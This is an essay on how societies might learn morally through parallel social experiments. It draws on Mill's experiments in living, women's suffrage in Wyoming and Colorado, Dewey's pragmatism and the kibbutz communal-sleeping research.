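# How societies learn morally by trying different ways of life in parallel

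## What does it mean for societies to learn by trying different things in parallel?

In distributed social experimentation, different communities live by different laws or customs at the same time, which lets people compare the results. The communities may be religious sects, towns, provinces or whole countries, and the differences between them need not be planned. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century English philosopher, defended a small-scale version that he called experiments in living. In these, a person or group tries an unusual way of life, and others judge its worth by how it turns out. Louis Brandeis, a justice of the United States Supreme Court, made a similar case for American states as policy laboratories, where others can see how a law works before deciding whether to copy it. Later writers extended the idea to entire cultures.

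Some of these writers make the strong claim that societies can learn in this way what is worth wanting as well as how to get it. That would be moral learning, a change in what people value or think right that comes from evidence or experience and improves their judgment. Values often change for other reasons, and people usually approve of the values they end up with, so their approval does not show that they have learned anything.

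### From difference to agreement

The process has five steps. Communities differ, live with the results, observe one another, copy or reject what they see, and perhaps converge, meaning that most settle on the same practice or judgment. The early history of women's suffrage shows these steps fairly clearly.

Wyoming, then a thinly settled American territory, gave women the vote in 1869. The Wyoming Legislature's commemorative resolution *SJ0003* (2019) describes a territory with six adult men for every adult woman, where some legislators perhaps hoped that suffrage would attract women settlers and others thought it simply right. The lawmakers were not running a test, but Wyoming's residents then lived with the law for a generation. How long people must live with a practice to learn from it depends on the feedback delay, the time between adopting the practice and being able to see its important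 effects. Disorder at the polls would show on the first election day, but a change in what girls expect of their lives might take decades to appear.

In 1893 members of the state's House of Representatives resolved unanimously that women's suffrage had "wrought no harm". They urged every civilized community to adopt it and asked the governor to send copies of the resolution to every legislature in the world. Outsiders also investigated. Helen Sumner studied neighbouring Colorado for a league of college-educated suffragists in New York, who wanted to know what the same law would do there. Using data from 1906, when Colorado's women had been voting for twelve years, Sumner (1909) judged in *Equal suffrage* that the experiment pointed towards "better citizenship".

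Diffusion is the spread of a practice or law from one community to others, whether or not anyone checked its results. Uptake is the use of an experiment's results by people who did not take part in it. When Colorado followed Wyoming, that was diffusion, but it was also uptake only if Coloradans had looked at Wyoming's record and given it some weight. A map of which states adopted a law, and when, doesn't show whether uptake occurred.

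Convergence is good once communities have had time to compare different practices. If they all adopt the same practice before its effects are visible, they agree without learning and lose the comparison that might have corrected them. They learn better with transient diversity, which is variety that lasts long enough for people to test the options and then gives way to agreement. One proposed way to preserve this diversity is through weak links, connections through which communities hear of each other's results only occasionally.

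In *Social Reform in a Complex World* (2020), the philosopher Jacob Barrett divides the same process into experimentation, selection and learning. In experimentation, groups use different rules at the same time. In selection, the rules, or the groups themselves, compete for adherents. In learning, each group monitors its own results and those of other groups, and adjusts. Selection is worth separating from learning because it can happen without any learning. For example, people can leave a failing town for a thriving one without knowing why it thrives.

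### Why parallel trials matter

Barrett argues that even good theorists cannot work out the best arrangement for a society in advance, because institutions interact. Generous welfare programmes might make a society more just, and so might open borders, but the two together might fail if the programmes could not support the new arrivals. Reforms also change which later reforms are possible, by creating interest groups or provoking a backlash. People therefore predict large and long-term effects badly, and are better at judging a change after it has happened. For this reason, Barrett treats a proposed reform as a hypothesis whose real test is how it works in practice.

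Trials take time, but communities can shorten the wait by running them in parallel. Suppose there are ten ways of organising some part of life, such as the punishment of crime, and each must run for 20 years before anyone can judge it. One community trying them in turn would need 200 years, while ten communities trying one each would need 20. More generally, with *n* options, *k* communities and a feedback delay of *d* years, the wait is *n*/*k*, rounded up to a whole number, times *d*. Four communities would get through the ten options in three rounds, or 60 years.

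Trying the options in parallel saves time, and it need not increase the total time people live under bad rules. If one of the ten options is best for everybody, a single community trying them in turn spends 180 years under the nine worse ones. Ten communities trying one each also spend a total of 180 community-years under worse options, since nine of them do so for 20 years each. If all ten communities instead moved through the list together, as they would under one national law, the total would be 1,800 community-years.

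This calculation assumes that all ten trials start together, that outsiders can see the results, and that what suits one place suits another. Trials in succession keep the place constant, but so much else changes over 200 years that comparing the first option with the last would be almost worthless. Parallel trials share a period but differ in place, which is a smaller but still serious problem. Reforms also interact, and real societies can try only a sample of the possible combinations. Ten reforms that a country can either adopt or not give 1,024 combinations, and 200 countries each trying a different one every 20 years would need six rounds, or 120 years, to get through them all.

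### Facts, means and ends

Suppose a town closes its shops on Sundays to try to fill its churches, and after some years the residents find that attendance has not risen. They have learned a fact about consequences. A neighbouring town that started a choir did better, so if the residents still want fuller churches, they have also learned something about means. They may also have come to value a day when everyone is free at once, which was not one of their original aims, and now think it worth the lost trade. If this new judgment is better than the old one, they have learned something about which ends are worth having, and only this is moral learning in the full sense.

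Barrett's analysis explains why the kinds are so easy to confuse. Anyone who assesses an institution has to work out its outcome and then judge that outcome by some standard of justice. His case for experiments concerns the outcome, and he leaves the choice of standard to the reader. Barrett and Buchanan (2023) go further in *Social experimentation in an unjust world*, arguing that experimentation can resolve uncertainty about both how to achieve valuable goals and which goals are worth pursuing.

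Popper and Hänni's *Moral Experiments* (2023) describes a case meant to show that a trial can bear on the second question alone. Suppose you usually lie when a friend asks about an unflattering dress, but this time you tell her the truth. She is a little hurt, then grateful, exactly as you predicted. You have learned no new fact about her, but you may find that you don't feel you have done wrong, and you may revise your view of when honesty is called for. Popper and Hänni treat such intuitions as data, though they concede that the data are messy and possibly biased, and that most real trials mix moral with empirical discovery. They regard experiments in living as largely empirical.

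The American philosopher John Dewey thought that fact and value were unavoidably mixed. Fuerstein explains in *Democratic Experiments* that Dewey took value judgments to be hypotheses. To call something worth pursuing is to predict that pursuing it will resolve a dissatisfaction, even once people fully understand what it involves, what means it requires and how it affects the other things they care about. Fuerstein illustrates this link with Elizabeth Anderson's history of British abolition. Defenders of slavery had assumed that freed people would not work beyond subsistence, but emancipation showed that wages were incentive enough. This economic finding also weakened the belief that black people were lazy by nature, on which the prediction had largely rested. That changed how people saw one another and, through that, what they thought was right.

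A serious objection is that the Sunday-closing town has merely got used to closing on Sundays. People form adaptive preferences by adjusting to their circumstances, and where this happens, contentment is weak evidence of a good life. The people who live under a practice know it best, but they are also the most likely to have adjusted to it. Outside observers are therefore somewhat useful, although they have habits of their own.

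### Trials, debates and drift

Distributed social experimentation only loosely resembles a controlled trial. In a controlled trial, a researcher assigns the treatment, often at random, and tries to hold everything else constant, whereas communities choose or inherit their own rules and differ in many other ways. People who choose to join an experiment also differ from those who do not, which makes its results hard to generalise. These problems remain even when the experiment is deliberately designed. The industrialist Robert Owen ran the Scottish mill village of New Lanark on his own theories of education and housing, presented it to the public as an experiment, and declared its principles universal. Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, points out that Owen published neither protocols nor data, so readers can judge little about the quality of his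 evidence, even though the outcomes were impressive.

Debate also differs from trying things in parallel, because people can exchange reasons about a practice that exists nowhere, and sometimes they never go on to try it. Fuerstein observes that in several well-known cases action came before agreement. In one, the United States Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954 despite massive opposition, which faded only over many years. In *Methods for the Experimenting Society*, the psychologist Donald Campbell (1991) described a society that would explore possibilities in action as well as in thought and simulation, and would rather try a new programme than commission a thorough study first. Such a society would still need debate, because somebody must decide what the results mean.

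For a society to learn from different ways of life, somebody must at some point compare the results and let the comparison affect a decision. Customs also spread through conquest, fashion, trade and imitation of the rich, and a practice can spread across a continent without anyone asking whether it did good where it began. The variation does not have to begin as a deliberate experiment. On Fuerstein's account, Dewey's experiments are deliberate interventions, but Wyoming's legislators had mixed motives and their law was just as informative.

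### Four ways to fail

Barrett and Buchanan name four problems that can stop social experiments from producing progress, and add that injustice can make all of them worse. Each problem gives us a question to ask about any supposed case of societies learning from one another.

Wyoming's experiment with women's suffrage was harder to interpret than its champions thought. In one of the undated *Colby speeches*, the suffrage campaigner Clara Bewick Colby claimed that suffrage was the only feature Wyoming did not share with its western neighbours, and credited it with every marked difference, including a divorce rate one quarter of theirs. She reported that Wyoming held 74 prisoners in both 1880 and 1890, although its population grew rapidly, and that the number of women among them fell from two to none. From this drop she inferred that voting improves women's morals. But a frontier state with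 few women could have had little divorce and few female prisoners for many other reasons. Barrett describes a dilemma that better statistics would reduce but not remove. Radical experiments change so much at once that causes are hard to trace, while small ones may not work the same way at the scale of a whole society.

The experiments a society runs may not be the ones that would teach it the most. Barrett and Buchanan call this the selection bias problem, and the bias is in which experiments take place rather than in who joins them. The philosopher Gregory Robson, whose work is summarised in Research Outreach's *Justice and community* (2022), attributes part of the problem to ordinary prudence. The people who try a new arrangement bear its risks, while anyone can learn from it by watching, so most people prefer to watch. Popper and Hänni similarly regard moral experiments as a public good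 that society should subsidise. Robson is more hopeful because he thinks a few intrepid people are enough. That may be true of communes and school curricula, but it is less plausible for a tax system or a constitution, which those few people could not change without majority support.

A society may learn the results of another's experiment without acting on them right away. In November 1910 the Australian Senate passed a motion declaring that women's suffrage had benefited the country and urging other nations to adopt it. One senator protested that it was impertinent to advise the British, according to the Auckland Star's *Woman Suffrage* (1910). The following May, as Hansard (1911) records, Philip Snowden asked the British prime minister, H. H. Asquith, whether he had received the resolution and considered acting on it. Asquith replied that he had received it, and that his government was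 still divided; a New Zealand paper published his answer under the title *Female Suffrage*. People on both sides of a dispute can also use the same results. The novelist Mrs Humphry Ward, a leading opponent of votes for women, praised Sumner's Colorado study as scholarly and open-minded and recommended it to readers for the anti-suffrage facts it contained.

Barrett rules out experiments that impose severe risks on people who have not accepted them, or whose burdens fall systematically on the already disadvantaged. Popper and Hänni point out a further risk of moral experiments, which is that people who have a real chance of learning that an act is wrong also have a real chance of doing wrong while finding out. Containment and reversibility limit the damage. An experiment is contained if its effects stay mostly within the community that tries it, and reversible if the community can stop. The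 opposite of reversibility is lock-in, where a practice or set of values can no longer be changed in response to new evidence. Robson therefore favours moderate experiments within a tradition over radical experiments with the tradition itself. This preference is sensible, but it makes it harder to answer some of the largest moral questions, which are about the tradition itself.

### When new options arrive quickly

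The arithmetic of parallel trials assumed a fixed list of options. If artificial intelligence makes a new way of working, governing or raising children possible every year, and each still takes 20 years to judge, then twenty will have arrived before anyone can judge the first. Popper and Hänni want society to encourage moral risk-taking in new fields, including AI. Whether that is good advice depends on how well each step of the process works when change is this fast. Communities may stop differing if their members consult the same few systems, and people may not live with one arrangement long enough for its slower effects to appear. AI might make it much easier to observe what happens elsewhere, but observers may not be able to tell which of many simultaneous changes caused what they see. If a community dislikes its neighbours' results and wants to refuse the technology, competition may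 force it to follow anyway. And if most communities converge within a few years, there may be none left whose different experience could show that the choice was a mistake.

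## What did Mill mean by experiments in living?

Mill argued for experiments in living in the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), where he called them "experiments of living". He had just defended freedom of opinion, and he thought the same reasons require that people be free to act on their opinions, as long as they do so at their own risk. He had in mind the lives of individuals more than the laws of states.

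### The argument

Mill's chapter is long and rather heated, but the argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are fallible about how to live, and most of what they take for truth is only half true.
2. People differ, so a life that suits one person may crush another.
3. Custom records what other people have learned from experience. It is therefore evidence about how to live, but it may be poor evidence about how a particular person should live.
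4. So the worth of different ways of life should be "proved practically" by people who choose to try them, provided they do not injure others.

Mill's arguments from human fallibility and from human difference support different conclusions. If people disagree about how to live only because they are ignorant, variety is useful until they know better. Mill makes this case for transient diversity when he writes that diversity is a good "until mankind are much more capable than at present" of seeing all sides of the truth. The argument from difference has no such time limit, because even people who knew everything about living would still live differently. Mill compares a life to a coat or a pair of boots, which fit only if someone makes them to measure or the buyer has a whole warehouse to choose from.

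Mill hoped it would become clear in time which unusual practices deserved to become customs, and he also denied that all lives should follow a small number of patterns. These views are compatible if some practices suit nearly everyone and others suit only a few. But Mill gives no way to tell which are which, and a single trial won't show it. If only the founder of a new way of life enjoys it, it may be a bad idea, or it may be good only for the founder.

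Mill was more moderate about custom than his reputation suggests. He thought it absurd to live as if nobody had learned anything before we were born. But he also thought that our ancestors' experience may have been too narrow, or that they may have misread it. Even if they read it correctly, their conclusions may fit only ordinary people in ordinary circumstances, and so not help someone unusual. And even when a custom is good and suits a person, following it only because it is the custom gives them no practice in choosing.

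Mill also values the exercise of judgment apart from any evidence an experiment produces. He imagines machines in human form that build houses, fight battles, try cases and even say prayers, and he thinks it would be a considerable loss to exchange even the stunted people of his own day for them. On this view, an experiment may be worth having even if it fails and nobody else learns from it, because the person who tried it has exercised judgment.

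Mill knew this would not move readers who had no wish to live unusually, so he added that they might learn from those who did. He admitted that few people's experiments would improve on established practice. He still wanted everyone to be free to try, because those few people need a free society to grow up in, and because unoriginal people cannot see the use of originality until someone has shown them.

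### Humboldt and the variety of situations

Mill took the epigraph of *On Liberty* from Wilhelm von Humboldt, a Prussian scholar and statesman, who wrote of the essential importance of human development "in its richest diversity". Humboldt held that the proper goal of a human being is to develop his powers as fully and harmoniously as possible. He thought this required freedom and a "variety of situations", meaning that people must grow up and live in different circumstances.

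Mill applied the second requirement to history, arguing that Europe had kept improving because its classes and nations had taken very different paths. They were intolerant of one another but rarely managed to suppress one another for long, and each eventually accepted some of what the others had found. He thought this learning began when people met someone unlike themselves and noticed what their own way of life lacked, or saw how they might combine the best of both.

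Mill's evidence for this was poor. He contrasted Europe with a China that had supposedly stood still for thousands of years, which was a common European prejudice and bad history. Even if he had been right about China, he could not have known which difference mattered, because the two civilisations differed in almost everything.

Mill's worry that people in his own country were becoming alike is more persuasive. In his account, people of different ranks, trades and neighbourhoods had once lived in practically different worlds, but now they read the same things, went to the same places, and had the same hopes and fears. He blamed education, railways and other communications, commerce and, above all, the power of public opinion. A society like this can still change quickly. Mill's example is fashion, which allows people to alter their clothes twice a year "provided all change together", but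 then nobody is still wearing the old clothes, so people can't compare them with the new ones.

### The limit set by harm

Mill thought people should be free to experiment as long as they don't injure others. In his example, a newspaper may print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but the law may punish a man who shouts it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. He applied the same limit to ways of living, so the risks of an experiment must fall on people who have accepted them.

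Most legislation fails this test, because a law binds those who voted against it. Mill's argument therefore does not extend directly to policy laboratories, though he gave the state a part in learning from experiments. In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, he proposed that government should collect and circulate the results of many people's trials, so that each experimenter could benefit from the rest. He also noticed how easily campaigners ignore such results. British campaigners were demanding a ban on alcohol sales even though several American states had repealed theirs as unenforceable, including Maine, whose law gave the movement its name.

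### Who judges the results?

*On Liberty* contains no procedure for deciding whether an experiment has succeeded. Mill came closest to one in *Utilitarianism* (1861), where he asked whether some pleasures are better in kind than others. To compare two pleasures, he proposed consulting competent judges, the people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, and would not give it up for any amount of the other, it is the higher pleasure. If they disagree, the majority decides. Mill also applied the test to whole ways of life, claiming that people who know and can enjoy both kinds of life prefer the one that uses their higher faculties.

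For an experiment in living, the competent judges would be converts, migrants and people who had joined and then left. Someone who has only ever lived in a commune would not qualify, and neither would a disapproving neighbour. The standard is sensible, but the people who meet it are rare and unrepresentative, because most people who leave a way of life do so because it suited them badly. Mill also thought that the capacity for nobler feelings dies easily from neglect, so someone who once knew both lives may no longer be fit to compare them. That may be true, but it gives defenders of any way of life an excuse to dismiss critics who once lived it.

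The judges' verdict is also in tension with *On Liberty*, where Mill says that if a person has reasonable sense and experience, his own way of arranging his life is best because it is his own. A majority of judges can't overrule that. The two books are easiest to reconcile if the verdict has the same standing as custom, as evidence that a person ought to consider. It is better evidence than most customs supply because it comes from people who have made the comparison.

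### The case of Mormon polygamy

In the following chapter, *Of the Limits to the Authority of Society over the Individual*, Mill tested his principles on Mormon polygamy, which he detested. The Mormons were a new American religious movement. A mob had killed their founder, their neighbours had driven them into the desert, and many people in Britain thought it would be right to send an expedition to make them conform.

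Mill called Mormon polygamy a direct breach of the principle of liberty, because it chained the women and released the men from any equal obligation to them. But he opposed suppressing it. The Mormons had withdrawn to a remote place and were not asking other countries to recognise their marriages. As long as they attacked nobody and let dissatisfied members leave, and the sufferers did not ask outsiders for help, Mill could see no principle except tyranny that would justify interfering. When one writer proposed a "civilizade" against them, Mill replied that no community has a right to force another to be civilised. He said opponents could instead send missionaries and argue against the doctrine at home.

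Mill objects here to the authority of outsiders over Mormon marriage, and his objection would stand even if nothing could be learned from the experiment. He thought the practice a backward step, expected no discovery from it, and never says here that the world might learn from it.

Mill's defence is harder to sustain where it depends on consent. He says the wives entered these marriages as voluntarily as other women entered theirs, and explains that because the world teaches women to think marriage the one thing they need, many would rather be one of several wives than no wife at all. This is an adaptive preference, and it weakens their consent. The freedom to leave helps somewhat, because women who leave can compare two ways of life and tell others. But leaving a desert settlement took money and somewhere to go, and a child could not leave at all. Anyone who wants to learn from such a community,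 as well as tolerate it, should ask how many of its members could really have left.

### Mill's breakdown as an experiment

In the most developed modern reading, *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, Anderson (1991) locates the central experiment in Mill's own life. She argues that his upbringing tested a theory of the good and that the theory failed.

The theory came from Jeremy Bentham, the founder of English utilitarianism, who held that pleasure is the only good and that pleasures differ only in amount. Mill's father educated him on Bentham's principles. In a passage of his *Autobiography* quoted in *John Stuart Mill, Stoic*, Mill says that reading Bentham in 1821 gave him an aim in life, to be "a reformer of the world", and that he identified his own happiness entirely with it. In 1826, aged 20, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about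 at once. He realised that he would not, and fell into a long depression. He began to recover when a scene in a French memoir moved him to tears, and later found lasting help in Wordsworth's poetry.

On Anderson's reading, Bentham's theory could neither explain this crisis nor supply a remedy. She argues that the theory also undermines itself. The higher pleasures consist partly in recognising that something is beautiful, dignified or noble. Someone who comes to see beauty as merely a cause of pleasant feelings will find it harder to enjoy in this way, so believing the theory destroys some of the pleasure it is meant to promote. Mill's later view, which ranked goods and gave a large place to imagination and feeling, explained both what he had lacked and why poetry helped. For Anderson, the crucial test of a conception of the good is whether it offers a personally compelling way of understanding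 oneself that can also explain and resolve the crisis, and of the two views only Mill's later one passed.

This is a good account of how a life could count against a theory, but the evidence is thin. It comes from one man, who wrote the story down decades later, after he had changed his mind. His upbringing also tested several things at once, so a Benthamite could blame his father's severity or the punishing programme of study. A Benthamite could also point out that Bentham's theory easily counts a miserable young man as a bad result. Anderson partly answers these objections by treating ideas such as dignity and nobility like the theoretical terms of a science, which researchers test as parts of a larger theory. If we compare the two theories as wholes, Mill's later one does seem to make better sense of the entire episode. Her reading leaves open the more general question of whether experience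 can test values at all.

### Muldoon's social version, and Owen's village

In *Expanding the justificatory framework of Mill's experiments in living* (2015), the philosopher Ryan Muldoon moves the experiment from the individual to society. He would justify a political culture by its members' ability to reject the consensus and try alternatives, whereas many political philosophers hold that a society justifies its rules by finding reasons that all its members can share. Schliesser explains that these trials can explore what is right, meaning fair terms for living together, as well as what makes a life good. The trials have no end point because Muldoon wants perspectives to compete permanently.

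Muldoon adds that experiments can reveal why existing arrangements work. Mill's remarks on Sunday rest suggest an example. He opposed religious laws against Sunday amusements, but he agreed with workers who feared that if everyone worked on Sundays, they would all do seven days' work for six days' wages. If a town abolished its day of rest and found some years later that weekly pay had not risen, it would learn that the custom had spared its workers an extra day's work for no extra pay. One person working on Sundays could not discover this, and might even earn more, so customs like this one can be tested only by groups.

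A custom's survival counts in its favor only if people could actually have abandoned it. If anyone who departs from the custom loses friends and employment, its survival shows very little.

Schliesser traces the social version back to Robert Owen's mill village at New Lanark, half a century before *On Liberty*. Owen's father-in-law, David Dale, had run the mills before him, and Owen called Dale's efforts only a partial experiment. Schliesser takes him to mean that Dale had not fully controlled the villagers' surroundings. Owen thought he was testing his principles more than his workers, and the village school taught those principles to children from a very early age. Like Muldoon's experiments, New Lanark was collective, lasted for years and put a set of principles into practice. But Owen had little interest in individual freedom, and he proposed to extend the scheme to the whole nation from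 above. Schliesser suggests reading *On Liberty* partly as an attack on this way of thinking.

Owen's principles were also largely Benthamite, so Bentham's ideas apparently succeeded at New Lanark but failed for the young Mill. But Owen judged his trial by profits and good order, which a visitor could see, while Mill judged his by how his life felt to him. During his depression Mill carried on mechanically with his usual work, so an observer using Owen's measures would have counted him as a success. New Lanark's accounts likewise could not have shown whether any of its villagers felt as Mill did. A social experiment needs first-person reports as well as outward results, at least if it is supposed to show what is worth wanting.

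### Stephen's objections

The lawyer James Fitzjames Stephen, himself a utilitarian, attacked Mill in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873). As Stuart Warner explains in Liberty Fund's *Stephen's Critique of Mill's Idea of Liberty* (1993), Stephen valued liberty only for its effects. He thought asking how much liberty people should have was like choosing the size of a hole in a water pipe without considering the water, the pipe or what the water was for. Experience might show that compulsion does good in one case and harm in another, so no general rule could settle the matter beforehand. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick largely disliked the book, but in his *Review of Fitzjames Stephen, Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873) he agreed with Stephen that Mill was seeking absolute practical rules, which a utilitarian is not entitled to.

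Riley (2024), in *Resolving Mill's Absolutism Problem*, defends Mill by counting a person's free action as part of the outcome, along with whatever follows from it. An absolute rule can then be consistent with an unusual kind of utilitarianism. Stephen would presumably ask why free action should weigh so much. A plainer reply is that a firm rule protects experiments from the people most likely to misjudge them. Without one, the majority would usually do the weighing in each case, and Mill thought its opinion about conduct that doesn't affect it was as likely to be wrong as right.

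Stephen also argued that morality works by coercion, since fear of the neighbours' disapproval restrains far more people than the criminal law does. Law & Liberty's *A Victorian Case for Ordered Liberty* quotes his conclusion that Mill's principle "would condemn every existing system of morals". This overstates what Mill said, since Mill allowed public opinion to punish people who hurt others and objected only when it punished conduct that concerned nobody else. Stephen came close to agreeing, because he wanted both law and public opinion to respect privacy scrupulously. He compared using either to regulate family life or friendship to removing an eyelash from a man's eye with a pair of tongs.

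Stephen's most serious objection is that most people, without the discipline of morality, drift into idle and empty lives. If he was right, loosening that discipline would produce few experiments and a great deal of idleness. Mill can reply that he needs only a few successful experimenters, as long as others can recognise a good example and follow it. He can add that Stephen's claim is a prediction, which could be tested by letting some communities relax their customs. But if Stephen was right, many people would still be harmed by the freedom that let a few make discoveries.

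### Swan's Small Town

Swan (2007), in *When Experiments in Living Go Awry*, finds a difficulty in Mill's position. Mill wanted to protect individuality from social pressure, but he also allowed people to act on their low opinion of a neighbour by avoiding him and warning others against him, as long as they did not "parade the avoidance".

Swan imagines a man called John who openly takes up a practice that most people in his small town think immoral. Some want to shout and bang pots outside his house. Others want to ostracise him until he promises to stop. Mill would forbid both, because they are organised attempts to punish. A few people plan to argue with John individually, and the rest will keep away from him and advise their friends to do the same. Mill would permit these responses. But if enough people respond in these ways, John ends up as isolated as if the town had organised a boycott,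 and he may give up the practice merely to be left in peace.

Swan's solution is that Mill cared whether people respect John's individuality, not whether they damage it. A neighbour who offers honest reasons respects him, even if he gives in only because he cannot bear confrontation. She does not respect him if she lies to him, or bullies him because she knows he will give in. Swan accepts that, on this reading, followers of Mill must tolerate more social pressure than they usually do. He also suggests that such pressure can strengthen character, and quotes an earlier essay in which Mill complained that English gentlemen could not stand ridicule.

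This makes Mill consistent, but neighbours who merely keep their distance can still spoil the experiment. If John stops because he is lonely, the town learns nothing about the practice and may well conclude that it failed on its merits. If only the toughest people persist, others will learn little from their results about how the practice would suit anyone else. The best reply for a follower of Mill is that John could move. His neighbours can end the experiment in one town, but they cannot easily end it everywhere if other towns have different prejudices. That reply depends on Humboldt's variety of situations, which Mill believed was diminishing in England every day.

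## Can living a certain way show whether it is good?

Anderson treats Mill's depression as evidence against Bentham's theory of the good, which makes sense only if experience can count against a value. Dewey thought it could, because he took value judgments to be predictions. Most of the time people just like or dislike things. A child who shouts "goody!" at an ice cream cone is making no claim, so no later event could prove the child wrong. People start to judge when acting on a liking causes trouble. *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a woman who discovers that ice cream gives her stomach aches. She could give it up, take pills or switch to a lactose-free kind. She decides that switching is best, but she would be proved wrong if the substitute tasted of chalk.

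Enjoyment alone would not prove her right, since she enjoyed the ordinary ice cream too. The wider consequences also count, including those for other people and for her own character. So even if everyone in a town enjoys a custom, they have not confirmed that it is good until someone has examined its other effects. Even then the conclusion is provisional, because circumstances change and nobody knows how untried alternatives would turn out.

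Critics reply that experience of this kind tests only means, since the woman already wanted to be free of pain and only found out how. Dewey answered that people don't fully know what they want until they see what getting it would involve and what it would lead to. Suppose a walker on her way to a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only log across it is narrow, she has poor balance, and there is a hungry-looking bear on the far side. She decides that she no longer wants to go to the lake, so what she learned about the means has changed her end. A critic can say that she decided out of a fear of injury she already had. Dewey accepted that every inquiry rests on something people already value, but different inquiries can rest on different things, so people can later examine what they now take for granted.

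Dewey's reply is a good answer to the idea that all reasoning about how to live serves one fixed goal, but a weaker answer to a cruel man who has examined all his desires and is satisfied with every one. Dewey would say that a desire is good only if we could approve of a person who had it, and that good people have foresight and wide sympathies. That seems right, but sympathy is then part of the standard we use to judge the results, and the cruel man may never develop it from his own experience.

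### Three views of what there is to learn

Moral realists believe that some things are good or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, people learn when their beliefs come closer to these truths, and experience can help even if the truths do not depend on it. Popper and Hänni compare this to children learning arithmetic on their fingers. They also suggest that a soldier who sees people die around him might perceive something about the value of life that he had missed.

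Pragmatists such as Dewey need no such independent truths. *Dewey's moral philosophy* (Welchman, 2010) explains that Dewey thought value judgments could be true or false in a practical sense, even without special moral facts for them to match. On this view, people learn when they replace a judgment that fails in practice with one that handles their problem better. They may also learn that they had misunderstood the problem, as a doctor may reconsider a diagnosis when the treatment fails.

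Others think values are only attitudes, and that nothing makes an attitude correct. They can still count finding out what one cares about as learning. Someone who has always admired communal life may join a commune, miss having a door to close, and realise that privacy matters more to him than he thought. He may also notice that his reactions conflict and try to make them consistent.

People who hold these views disagree most about what convergence would mean. If two communities in similar circumstances know everything about each other and still disagree, a realist will usually conclude that at least one is mistaken. Someone who thinks values are attitudes can say that both have finished learning. A pragmatist will ask whether each way of life solves the problems people there have. But all three can use the same experiments, because they all accept that people often misjudge what they would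 endorse if they saw it up close.

### Why not just imagine it?

Popper and Hänni argue that people can learn things by acting that they would not learn by thinking, even though a thought experiment costs less than a commune and hurts nobody. They begin with studies of the trolley problem, in which a person can divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. In one small study, people were more willing to sacrifice the one person in virtual reality than on paper. In another, people who believed they were really choosing whether one mouse or five would get an electric shock were more likely to intervene than people who only imagined the choice. So people choose differently when a choice seems real, though this does not show that they choose better. It would be closer to moral learning if facing one real dilemma changed how people handled the next, but Popper and Hänni knew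 of no study that tested this.

They also point out that anyone can stop thinking about an imaginary tram without consequence, so there is little pressure to think hard, and people can easily give whatever answer makes them look principled. Their best argument is that a thought experiment includes only the considerations its author already has in mind, whereas real situations can confront people with something they had not known was important. A founder planning a commune might weigh equality against efficiency, and discover only after moving in how much it matters who comes when a child cries at night.

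A person with a perfect imagination might not need to act to get moral information. Popper and Hänni compare the case to the Michelson–Morley experiment, whose puzzling result about the speed of light helped lead to special relativity. A clear enough thinker might have reached the theory from earlier evidence, but the experiment made it much easier. Their claim that people can get some moral information only by acting is therefore most plausible for people with ordinary imaginations.

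If living a certain way can show whether it is good, it is better to find out early. Popper and Hänni imagine someone with 10,000 days to live who thinks it equally likely that animals matter morally and that they don't, and who tosses a coin each day to decide whether to eat meat. If animals matter, a vegan day is worth 100 units and a meat-eating day 0. If they don't, a vegan day is worth 100 and a meat-eating day 200. On day *T* he can take a chicken-butchering class that will settle the question. Whichever view is correct, the coin picks the worse diet half the time, and he loses 100 units each time it does. Knowing the answer is therefore worth 50 units a day, and the class is worth 50 × (10,000 − *T*). That is 450,000 units on day 1,000 but only 50,000 on day 9,000. Their draft gives double these values, apparently because it leaves out the days when the coin picks the better diet.

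The example assumes that the class reveals the truth. A squeamish student might be horrified whatever the moral status of chickens, just as many people would be horrified the first time they saw surgery. Popper and Hänni admit that moral experiments can all go wrong in the same way, and then ten of them show little more than one. Communities that share a prejudice also tend to misread their results in the same direction.

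### What the kibbutzim tried

The Israeli kibbutz is one of the best-documented experiments in living. Jewish socialists, mostly from Russia and Eastern Europe, founded the first in 1910 and most of the others in the 1930s and 1940s. Members owned everything jointly, and each received an equal share of the income regardless of ability or effort. They governed themselves democratically and were free to leave.

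They also brought up their children together. The children ate, washed, played and slept in a children's house, and saw their parents in the afternoon and evening. *"Children of the Dream" Revisited* (Aviezer, Van IJzendoorn and colleagues, 1994) explains that the founders wanted to keep children safe, free women to work as men's equals, and raise people suited to communal life. In the early years the children slept in the only brick building while the adults lived in tents. At night two watchwomen, who changed each week, looked after all the children under 12 by listening over intercoms and making rounds.

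Some kibbutz members had doubts about communal sleeping in the 1950s, the movement to end it grew in the 1960s and 1970s, and by 1994 only 3 of the 260 kibbutzim still had it. Equal sharing of income lasted longer. *Economic Crisis and Disillusionment from Socialism* (Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and colleagues, 2025) describes how kibbutzim borrowed heavily from the 1970s, mainly for better housing and other facilities. When the government acted against inflation in 1985, interest rates rose and left many kibbutzim with debts they could not manage. From the end of the 1990s, many let members keep their own earnings, less a tax that supported older members and very low earners, after debating the change for two years on average. By 2004 only about 15 per cent still shared income equally.

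Ending communal sleeping may have added to the debts that later helped to end equal sharing. Families needed larger homes before their children could sleep there, and many kibbutzim took on heavy financial obligations to build them.

### From what happened to what is good

David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that writers on morals move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining how one follows from the other. The research on communal sleeping shows both this difficulty and how far Dewey's approach can address it.

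*Sleeping Out of Home in a Kibbutz Communal Arrangement* (Sagi, Van IJzendoorn and colleagues, 1994) compared 23 infants who slept in children's houses with 25 who slept at home, all aged 14 to 22 months. Both groups spent the day in similar infant houses. In a standard procedure, the mother left the room twice for three minutes, and researchers who did not know where the child slept judged the reunions. Securely attached infants were somewhat upset when their mother left and calmed down when she returned. The insecure infants typically sought contact with their mother and resisted it at the same time. Of the infants who slept at home, 80 per cent were secure, compared with 48 per cent of those who slept in children's houses. With so few infants, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 58 percentage points.

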